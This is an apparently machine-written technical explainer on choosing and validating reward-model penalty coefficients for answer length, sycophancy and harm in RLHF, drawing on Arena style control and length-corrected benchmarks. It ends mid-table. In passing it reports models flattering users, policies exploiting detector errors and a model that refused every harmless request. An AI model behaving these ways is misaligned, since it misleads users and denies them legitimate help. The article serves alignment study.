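# How reward-model coefficients for length, sycophancy and harm penalties are set and validated

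## What a penalty coefficient does in a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers first collect preference data by having people, or sometimes another AI model, choose between two answers to the same prompt. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning its probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt.

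A reward model's score rarely covers everything a developer cares about. Training against it can produce answers that run too long, endorse whatever the user already believes (sycophancy), or supply harmful material. A common remedy is to measure the fault separately, multiply that measurement by a penalty coefficient, written λ, and subtract the result from the score. The coefficient sets how much reward-model score the developer will give up to remove one unit of the fault.

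These weights affect how deployed models behave, and adding a new term to a reward can dilute the existing ones even if their coefficients stay the same. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then running in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. "The set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior", OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

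### From pairs of answers to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. The online textbook RLHF Book derives it from the assumption that every answer has a hidden strength p, and that answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as eʳ turns this into

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the score. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

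To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. They then train it to minimise

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the judge preferred and y⁻ the one the judge rejected. The loss is about 0.693 when the two scores are equal, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and falls towards zero as the preferred answer pulls ahead. If the rejected answer leads, the loss keeps growing with the gap.

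Reward models vary widely in quality. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA researchers put a linear layer on a 72-billion-parameter model and trained it on human comparisons for only one pass through the data, because longer training did not help. The reward model in *OR Else* was built on a frozen 1-billion-parameter model and trained on 8,000 pairs. It ranked only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly. Such a model's scores contain a lot of noise, which competes with any penalty subtracted from them.

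The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this constant can vary from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute utility.

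The offset of a reward model's raw scores is arbitrary, but their scale has some meaning under Bradley-Terry, since doubling every score makes the predicted preferences more extreme. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats both as arbitrary. The scale also depends on how consistently the judges chose and on details of training. For example, Meta used a loss for Llama 2 that required a wider gap between scores where judges had expressed a stronger preference, and dropped this requirement for Llama 3. Two good reward models can agree on every ranking and still spread their scores very differently.

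### Training the policy against the score

The policy starts from a base policy, π_base, which can already follow instructions. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one. The KL term keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives both as reasons for including the term. The optimisation strength β sets how hard training pushes towards high reward. Many texts, including RLHF Book, instead write β in front of the KL term, where a larger β weakens that push, so their β is 1/β here.

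This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as their starting point:

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

Training multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7. Real training algorithms only approximate this result.

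A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the base policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. N plays the role that β plays in training, because a larger N selects answers from further into the high-scoring tail. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-N, whereas in training the size of the gaps between them matters too.

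### Where the penalties enter

With all three penalties in place, the reward becomes

R = r − λ_length · L − λ_syc · S − λ_harm · H,

where L is the answer's length, S its sycophancy and H its harmfulness. The plainest way to apply the formula is to compute the sum during policy training. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, do this at OpenAI: they take a reward model that has learned only helpfulness and add a weighted sum of safety features to its score. They could have turned their safety rules into comparisons and trained the reward model on those, but they expected some of the detail in the rules to get lost on the way.

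A developer can instead give the reward model several outputs. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes an NVIDIA reward model that predicts human ratings, from 0 to 4, of an answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For policy training, the researchers combined these into 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, giving complexity and verbosity coefficients of zero. They reasoned that a model with a separate verbosity output is less likely to score an answer higher on the other four just because it is long. Developers can change the coefficients without retraining the reward model.

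The reward model's training loss can also include the correction. Shen and colleagues trained a second, much smaller model alongside the main one to absorb the effect of length, then discarded it before policy training. This leaves no λ_length in the reward to increase if the answers later turn out to be too long.

A weighted sum has a known weakness, which is that a high enough score on one quality can offset a failure on another. Wang and colleagues give an example with two reward models, say for helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer beats a reference answer with probability 0.9 on both qualities, while another does so with probability 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The two answers have the same sum of raw Bradley-Terry scores. Wang and colleagues propose adding the logarithms of the win probabilities instead, which favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. *Mitigating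 the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) combines additive and multiplicative penalties. Its reward subtracts 0.4 for each retrieval fault but multiplies everything by zero if the policy hallucinates a tool call, so quality elsewhere cannot make up for that error.

### Three answers and three coefficients

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks what to take. Answer A agrees at length. Answer B briefly corrects the mistake. Answer C doesn't address the belief and recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Let λ_length be 0.001 per token (a word or a piece of one), λ_syc 0.5 and λ_harm 2. S is 1 if the answer is sycophantic and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise.

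| Answer | Score r | Tokens | Penalties | Total | Total if r is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, agrees with the false belief | 2.0 | 400 | 0.4 + 0.5 | 1.1 | 19.1 |
| B, corrects it | 1.6 | 200 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 15.8 |
| C, harmful | 2.4 | 300 | 0.3 + 2 | 0.1 | 21.7 |

C scores highest on the reward model alone. With the penalties, B scores highest, and best-of-N would return B if these were the three candidates. Training would shift probability among the answers rather than select one. If the base policy gives the three answers equal probability and β is 1, training without penalties would raise C to 47% and leave B at 21%. With the penalties, C would get 14% and B 50%. A would also gain, from 32% to 37%, despite its sycophancy penalty, because the harm penalty takes so much probability away from C. At β = 5, the same coefficients would give B about 82%.

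The Bradley-Terry formula can also convert these penalties into preference rates. With a λ_harm of 2, a harmful answer beats a harmless one of the same length only if the reward model predicts that judges would prefer it more than 88% of the time. The break-even point is 62% for the sycophancy penalty of 0.5 and 55% for 200 extra tokens. A high enough score can outweigh any of these penalties. For example, C would overtake B again with a score above 3.7.

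If every r is multiplied by ten and the coefficients stay the same, the reward model's ranking doesn't change, but C wins again, with about 93% of the probability at β = 1. The harm penalty still subtracts 2, but relative to the rewards, that is only as large as 0.2 was before. Multiplying the coefficients by ten as well would restore B's lead. Adding a constant to all three scores, instead of multiplying them, would have changed nothing. Readers can therefore learn very little from a reported coefficient such as "λ = 0.5" unless the paper also gives the scale of the reward.

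Penalties that are too large relative to the positive reward have disrupted training in practice. In *TherapyGym* (2026), researchers trained therapy chatbots on skill scores between 0 and 1 and tried safety-penalty coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Values of 0.2 and 1 often pushed the total reward below zero early on and destabilised training. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 without the penalty and 0.13 with it, and the researchers chose a coefficient of 0.1. The λ_harm of 2 in the example above would have been far too large for these chatbots. In *RLNVR* (2025), penalties for repetition, echoing and other faults added up until they outweighed positive rewards of 0.1 to 0.8, and the model fell back on echoing simple text. The researchers cut the penalties by 60–75% and suggest keeping the largest possible total penalty below half the typical positive reward. That rule of thumb comes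 from one system, but penalties can outweigh rewards in others too. Some training algorithms also rescale rewards before using them, which can change a coefficient's effect.

### Measuring length, sycophancy and harm

The example took L, S and H as given. In practice they differ a good deal in how far one can trust them.

Developers have reason to watch answer length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reward training doubled one model's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Length is easier to measure than sycophancy or harm because a program can count tokens exactly, but the developer still has to decide which tokens to count and what to compare them with. *How2Everything* (2026) counts the tokens in the final answer, and its length reward decays once that count leaves a band around the length of a reference answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares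 each answer with others to the same prompt, and has one coefficient for the model's reasoning and another for its final answer. A coefficient set for a per-token penalty cannot be carried over to either scheme.

A sycophancy penalty needs an agreement detector, which is a classifier, probe or judging model that scores how far an answer endorses the user's stated view. Shapira and colleagues define this score, A, as a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on whether the view is true. They subtract λA only on prompts where the user's view is false, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. This requires knowing which prompts contain a false view, so researchers often take quiz questions with known answers and add a remark in which the user leans towards a wrong one.

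The detector can be a language model acting as judge, a small classifier, or a linear probe, which is a simple classifier applied to another model's internal activations. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) applies the probe to the reward model. Sycophantic answers get positive scores and other answers get negative ones, so resisting the user can increase the reward as well as avoid a penalty. All these detectors make mistakes, partly because users often imply a view without stating it and soft endorsement looks much like neutrality. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy under training may learn to exploit the detector's systematic errors.

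Many personal questions have no factual answer to check a response against. In a 2026 passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic describes a classifier that instead judges whether its model Claude pushes back, holds its position when challenged, praises ideas in proportion to their merit and speaks frankly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality. A penalty based on this classifier would punish different behavior from a penalty for agreeing with false statements, even if both were called S.

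A harm penalty needs a written definition of what counts as harmful. Without precise instructions, annotators follow their own habits. Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators, for example, preferred answers that gave users at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. Mu and colleagues start from a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which sets out whether the model should refuse, decline with sympathy or comply. They break both policies into yes-or-no statements, such as whether the answer contains judgemental language, and a language model estimates the probability that each is true. H is then a weighted sum of about twenty features. Its accuracy depends on the language model as well as the policies. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, their largest grader was right 94% of the time and their smallest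 44%.

The written policy must also cover harmless requests that look dangerous. If the reward only penalizes harmful answers, the easiest way for a model to avoid the penalty is to refuse everything. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, known as over-refusal, is also a fault. *Adaptive Safe Context Learning* handles this with a separate reward for answering sensitive but legitimate prompts.

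### Choosing the coefficients

Developers need two sets of prompts or comparisons that are kept out of training. They use the validation set to choose between settings, including coefficients, and the test set only once, after all the choices, to estimate how well the final setting works. *HelpSteer2* held back 5% of its data as a validation set for choosing among saved versions of the reward model. But it chose the weights 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45 because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 comparisons on which it also reported its reward models' accuracy. This made RewardBench a validation set for the weights, though the effect on the reported accuracy is probably small because there were only three weights to choose.

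Developers set coefficients in four main ways. They can estimate them from preference data, try several values on held-out prompts and keep the best, or set a limit on behaviour, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, and derive the coefficient that meets it. They can also correct the reward model itself so that it needs fewer penalties. People who favour different approaches disagree about what developers can learn from user preferences, since users who enjoy flattery are unlikely to favour a penalty on it. They also disagree about whether a coefficient's size predicts its effect during training, and about which checks show that the trained model behaves as intended.

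## Estimating coefficients from preference data

People trade one quality against another whenever they choose between answers that differ in several ways. Someone who picks a long, friendly answer over a short, accurate one has given up some accuracy for length and warmth. With enough of these choices, a regression can estimate how much each quality counts with the average voter. It adds measured features to the Bradley-Terry model:

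P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here s is the strength of the person or model that wrote the answer, and each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length. Each γ is a fitted coefficient that measures how much that feature affects the choice.

Estimating coefficients by regression on preference votes has several advantages. The coefficients are in log-odds, the same unit as a Bradley-Terry reward, so the developer can judge whether 0.5 is large. Long answers also tend to contain more lists, and fitting both features together estimates the effect of each with the other held fixed, whereas penalties chosen one at a time could punish the same thing twice. The regression also gives confidence intervals, and it needs no training runs, only votes that often exist already. To turn γ into a penalty, the developer subtracts γz from the score, which cancels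 the feature's effect on voters' choices. γ measures how strongly voters prefer the feature, but it doesn't show whether that preference should be cancelled.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The best-known regression of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In 2024 LMSYS, the research group then running the site, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the group's method, called style control.

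The ordinary ranking comes from a logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row X with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others, and the outcome Y is 1 if the left model wins. The regression finds the model strengths β for which σ(Xβ) best fits the outcomes. Style control adds a second set of columns, Z, for the style differences between the two answers, with coefficients γ, and fits σ(Xβ + Zγ). The strengths β then compare the models as if their answers had the same style.

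The length column in Z is

normalise[(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)].

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens get a value of 0.02 before normalising, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS treated the counts of headers, list items and bold passages the same way.

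Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists overlapped with the preference for length. When the regression included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

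In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji count and five grades of tone to the regression. A language model graded the tone of each chatbot's side of the conversation. Length still had a coefficient of 0.2381, while the emoji coefficient was about zero (−0.0039). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this raw rate doesn't adjust for length or for which models tend to be cheerful. The fitted tone coefficients are small (0.0285 for very positive and −0.0258 for neutral). Leaving length and formatting out of the regression would have made the gap between them about 60% larger. The effect of tone also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

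*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same regression and states that each coefficient multiplies the relative difference after standardising it over all the votes. The length coefficient of 0.2381 is therefore the effect of one standard deviation of that difference, not of one extra token or a doubling in length. Since σ(0.2381) is 0.56, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time, an advantage of about 41 points on the Arena's rating scale.

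The 56% applies only when the two answers would otherwise be equally likely to win. If an answer already has an 88% chance of winning, the same extra length raises that chance to about 90%. To account for this, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) switches a feature from negative to positive in each of a set of real comparisons, holds the length difference fixed, and reports the average change in the predicted chance of winning.

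A coefficient on relative length also can't be converted into a single penalty per token, because the effect of adding tokens depends on how long the answer already is. If the standard deviation of the relative difference were 0.3 (an invented figure), adding 200 tokens to a 200-token answer would be worth 0.26 in log-odds, but adding them to a 2,000-token answer would be worth only 0.04. A flat penalty of 0.001 per token would subtract 0.2 in both cases.

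### How far the coefficients carry over

Style control has been the default view of the Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, and LMArena's open-source package *Arena-Rank* lets anyone run it on their own votes. The results differ between sets of votes. In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant. Visitors to a conference and a website voted on the assistants, and the agents then used the votes to train their models further. The researchers fitted the coefficients separately for each round, from 795 and 1,096 votes.

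| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | *RSI Arena*, round 1 (95% interval) | *RSI Arena*, round 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

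The length estimates are compatible with the Arena's, though the intervals are wide. The list estimates are seven to nine times as large as the Arena's 2024 figure and are not compatible with it. A developer who used the Arena's list coefficient would have corrected far too little for lists with these models and voters.

More votes narrow the intervals but don't determine which features belong in the regression. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when they fitted bold alone, 19% when they added other formatting, and 11% when they also added length and language. Vocabulary variety, which the Arena's style control leaves out, was associated with 16.8% higher odds. These percentages can't be compared with the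 Arena's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the raw difference between answers rather than the relative difference.

A single coefficient also averages over prompts on which people want different things. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time on typical prompts, and 66% of the time when one of the study's measures of the prompt was one standard deviation higher. A fixed λ_length would be too strict on some prompts or too lenient on others.

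The Bradley-Terry form may also fit comparisons between similar answers poorly. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in 1.8 million Arena votes that comparisons between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the fitted scores implied. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details in which they differ. Policy training also compares similar answers, since they all come from one model. A coefficient fitted on votes between unrelated models could therefore understate how much a difference in style matters in policy training, though nobody has measured this for length.

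### The same regression for an automatic judge

Developers often use a language model in place of human voters. The AlpacaEval benchmark, for example, has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's and gives the probability that the tested model's is better. Developers could raise their scores just by making their models' answers longer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length.

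They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts with three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model + φ · tanh(length gap / its standard deviation) + instruction).

The model term measures how good the tested model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term measures how hard the task is for the baseline. Because the tanh function flattens out, a huge gap in length counts for little more than a large one. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all the instructions to get the corrected win rate. An evaluator needs only that win rate, but a developer setting a penalty would want the length coefficient φ, which was fit separately for each model.

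"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its correction for length bias by telling models either to be brief or to give as much detail as possible. The uncorrected win rate of one GPT-4 version ranged from 22.9% with the brief instruction to 64.3% with the detailed one. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models in common, the evidence for a real improvement is modest (p = 0.07). The Arena's votes at that time still reflected people's own taste for length, so the closer match suggests that the judge favored length more than people did.

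A developer could game the regression by truncating the answers on which a model does badly, so that its failures coincide with short answers. The regression would then attribute those failures to length, and the corrected score would rise. Dubois and colleagues therefore added weak regularization on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and only the remainder to length.

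*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied the Arena's version of the regression to another judge-based benchmark, Arena-Hard, and again found that length was the most influential style feature. Researchers still use the length control built into Arena-Hard's successor, for example to check a training method in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026). Length control is still needed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even among answers to the same question scored by the same judge.

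### Fitting a reward model's own length curve

A coefficient estimated from votes measures how much voters prefer longer responses. The reward model used to train the policy may reward length more or less than voters do, and its scores may be on a different scale. One remedy is to regress the reward model's scores on length instead of using votes.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of the answer's true quality and a bias that depends only on its length. Their simplest method, local averaging, corrects the score of a 900-character answer by subtracting the average score of all answers of roughly that length. The difference shows whether the answer is better or worse than others of similar length.

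Local averaging requires choosing a range of lengths to average over. A narrow range contains too few answers, and a wide one blurs how scores change with length. The researchers' second method, locally weighted regression, fits a straight line around each length, giving nearby answers more weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from the line. The researchers subtract the resulting smooth curve from the scores. They could correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

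Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.29 before correction. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character lowered it only to 0.21, because the penalty was too weak for some models and made others favour short answers. Locally weighted regression lowered it to 0.02. Combining the two corrections gave the largest average gain on RewardBench, 3.11 points. The fixed penalty's results show why one λ_length can't suit every reward model. The regression curve avoids this problem by taking its scale from the scores themselves.

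Huang, Qiu and colleagues also used the corrected scores to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained policies on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't run the reward model during training. Compared with policies trained using uncorrected scores, their length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates were about 9.5 points higher with Llama 3 8B and about 7 points higher with Gemma 2 9B. That measure also corrects for length, so it was likely to favour the method. The policies' scores on eight other benchmarks also fell less, which is more independent evidence.

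Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learn the curve with a small neural network and build the correction into the reward model. They begin by training an ordinary reward model, length bias included. The small network then sees only an answer's length and learns to produce a number r̂ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score r. In the last stage, the reward model trains on

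loss = |ρ(r, r̂)| − average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation. The second part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the first pushes the scores away from anything length alone can predict. As the reward model changes, the old curve goes out of date, so the two models take turns, training for eight steps each.

After correction, a reward model built from Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate on pairs where people preferred the longer answer (from 80.7% to 73.6%) and more accurate on pairs where they preferred the shorter one (from 56.9% to 65.7%). Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so a reward model can gain accuracy on this test just by favouring length. A developer who selected reward models by overall accuracy would have had no reason to use the corrected one.

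In best-of-8 sampling, the method raised the length-controlled win rate against a fixed reference model from 68.3% to 72.6% and shortened the average answer from 148 tokens to 125. With DPO, it raised the win rate from 58.6% to 62.2% and shortened the average answer from 254 tokens to 174. It also beat a two-headed reward model, which scores length and quality through separate outputs, by 1.2 points in best-of-8 and 3.3 points with DPO.

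The learned score rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A per-token penalty keeps growing at the same rate, so a λ_length large enough to cancel the bias among short answers will penalize a 500-token answer far too much.

### Weights over many attributes

Developers can also use regression to set weights for qualities that a judge has to rate, such as whether an answer respects privacy or avoids discrimination. If ψ_k is an answer's rating on rule k, the reward is the sum of w_k · ψ_k over all the rules, and a developer can choose the weights w that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. Each pair moves w_k in proportion to the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' ratings on that rule. If preferred and rejected answers get about the same ratings on a rule on average, these updates cancel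 out and the rule's weight stays near zero.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, looked for a way to predict which rules would turn out useless. A language model rated the answers in about 70,000 preference pairs against ten safety rules, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each rule, they computed the entropy of the ratings,

H = −Σ p · log p,

where p is the share of answers that got a particular rating. Entropy is low when most ratings fall on a few values and high when they spread evenly. The higher a rule's entropy, the less accurately it picked out the answer people had preferred. The correlation was −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on the other. It remained strong, at −0.89, when they used twenty rules and a smaller rating model.

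ENCORE turns this into weights without fitting them to choices at all:

w_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j / τ), with τ = 2.

A rule whose entropy is 2 higher than another's gets a weight about 2.7 times smaller. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that these weights gave 88.5% accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a neural network trained to set the weights. Most of the advantage over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

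Li and colleagues also prove that a "maximally entropic" rule gets almost no weight under the Bradley-Terry loss. The proof relies on the rule not rating preferred answers higher, but high entropy doesn't guarantee that. A rule could spread its ratings evenly from 0 to 1 and still always rate the better answer higher. Conversely, a rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, even though it can't distinguish between answers. Li and colleagues think a capable rating model would rarely produce constant ratings. The link between entropy and accuracy is best treated as a pattern in these datasets, useful for deciding how much to trust each rule. Because the weights sum to one, they don't determine how much safety as a whole should count against helpfulness.

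Fitting coefficients to preference data can produce unacceptable values. In clinical comparisons, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preference was negatively associated with ratings on safety-critical points, and that preferred answers were systematically longer. A regression on such data could give safety a negative coefficient.

### When length comes with quality

All these regressions are open to confounding because answer lengths weren't assigned at random. Longer answers often contain more explanation, evidence or caveats, and if the regression doesn't control for those, the length coefficient includes their effect.

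Suppose voters don't care about length, each unit of quality adds 1 to the log-odds of winning, and each extra 100 tokens brings 0.2 units of quality on average. A regression that includes length but not quality will give length a coefficient of roughly 0.2 per 100 tokens. Subtracting this length effect lowers the score of an answer with 300 extra tokens by 0.6, whether those tokens are padding or useful detail. This is the right correction for padding, but it also cancels the 0.6 that the useful detail added. The detailed answer then scores the same as a shorter one that left the detail out, so there is no longer a reason to include it.

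The Arena's regression partly separates length from quality by fitting a strength for every model. If one model is both better and wordier than the rest, its strength can account for the difference in quality. But a single strength can't account for differences between a model's own answers, such as when it writes more on prompts where it has more to say. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct.

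Curve-fitting is more vulnerable to error if answer quality depends on length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues have to assume that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero whatever their lengths. Zhao and colleagues train towards zero correlation with the length curve, but they question whether human preference is independent of length, since people often want detail and sometimes request it.

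Some results look like confounding. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar regression on votes from its chat application, with loading time as an extra feature. Users appeared to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate waiting with more careful thought, but concedes that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. Taking the coefficient at face value would mean rewarding slower answers.

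Adjusted rankings haven't been shown to measure capability better than unadjusted ones. When Zilinskas and colleagues applied their full set of controls, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the new ranking was better. They recommend publishing both rankings.

Length can also correlate with the traits that the other penalties target. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found a weak overall correlation between length and sycophancy scores (0.18), but a stronger one when users appealed to authority (0.55). Praise makes answers longer, and judges may also score longer answers higher. When users sought validation, the correlation was slightly negative because the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive. A regression on data like these can't cleanly separate λ_length from λ_syc.

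Measuring new content as well as length can help separate their effects on preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) includes length in its regression alongside an estimate of how much of each answer's content is absent from the other. The correlation between the two measures was low enough to include both in the same regression. However, the estimate doesn't capture whether the new content is correct or relevant.

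The more thorough approach is to vary length at random, which LMSYS proposed in 2024. An experimenter would prepare a short and a long version of an answer to the same prompt, then randomly assign each voter one version to compare with the same rival answer. Any difference in win rate would then come from the change the experimenter made, not from the kinds of prompts or models that tend to produce long answers.

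It is hard to make an answer longer without changing anything else. In the original data for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of pairs, so length and quality were almost impossible to separate. The researchers had new long answers written to a target word count and asked the same annotators to compare them with the original excellent ones. They concluded that even this didn't isolate length bias, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count may alter quality in other ways.

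A trial would need at least two kinds of long answer, one padded with repetition and one extended with relevant detail, each compared with the same short version. The effect of padding is the better guide to λ_length. If voters reward detail but not padding, a penalty on token count would also penalize the detail they value.

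## Tuning coefficients on held-out prompts

A developer can choose a coefficient λ by stating how the model should behave, trying several values, and keeping the one that gives the best answers to prompts held out of training. This doesn't require first working out what voters value.

Tuning lets the developer choose a coefficient by measuring its effect on the trained model's answers. A coefficient estimated from votes can turn out too weak or too strong, depending on the reward model's scale, the detector's errors and how strongly the training algorithm optimizes the reward. Tuning accounts for all three at once, since they all affect the answers being measured. The developer can also depart from the voters' preferences. If people vote for flattery, a regression will give flattery a positive value, but a developer who wants less of it can raise λ_syc until a test shows less. Confounding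 matters less too. A developer who wants answers half as long with no loss of accuracy doesn't need to know whether length or detail won the votes.

### From a goal to a tested setting

The tuning goal needs at least two measures, one for quality and one for the fault the penalty targets, because a single measure can hide a failure. When Mu and colleagues trained a baseline model on human safety ratings, it got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The comparisons for harmless prompts had included too few low-rated refusals, so the reward model scored refusing almost as highly as helping. The researchers added more low-rated refusals and retrained the baseline.

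The developer then puts the reward and the penalties on one scale. One way is to draw 32 answers to each validation prompt, score them on every term, and calculate each term's standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. Suppose the standard deviation averages 1.2 for the reward and 150 tokens for length. A λ_length of 1.2 / 150 = 0.008 would then give the length penalty the same spread as the reward, and the developer can express every λ_length in the sweep as a multiple of 0.008.

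A first sweep can be coarse, for example 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 times the matching value. It includes zero to show what happens without the penalty. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compares a run with a length penalty to one without. Without the penalty, the final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length. With it, both grew together and the answers stayed shorter. Two runs can show that a penalty matters, but not whether a weaker one would have done as well.

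Next, the developer plots quality against the fault, with one point for each setting, and discards any setting if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining settings form the frontier, where reducing the fault further means losing some quality. The results below, from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compare ways of controlling length in models trained to solve maths problems. AIME24 is a set of competition problems, and MATH500 is a generally easier set.

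| Length control | AIME24 score | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
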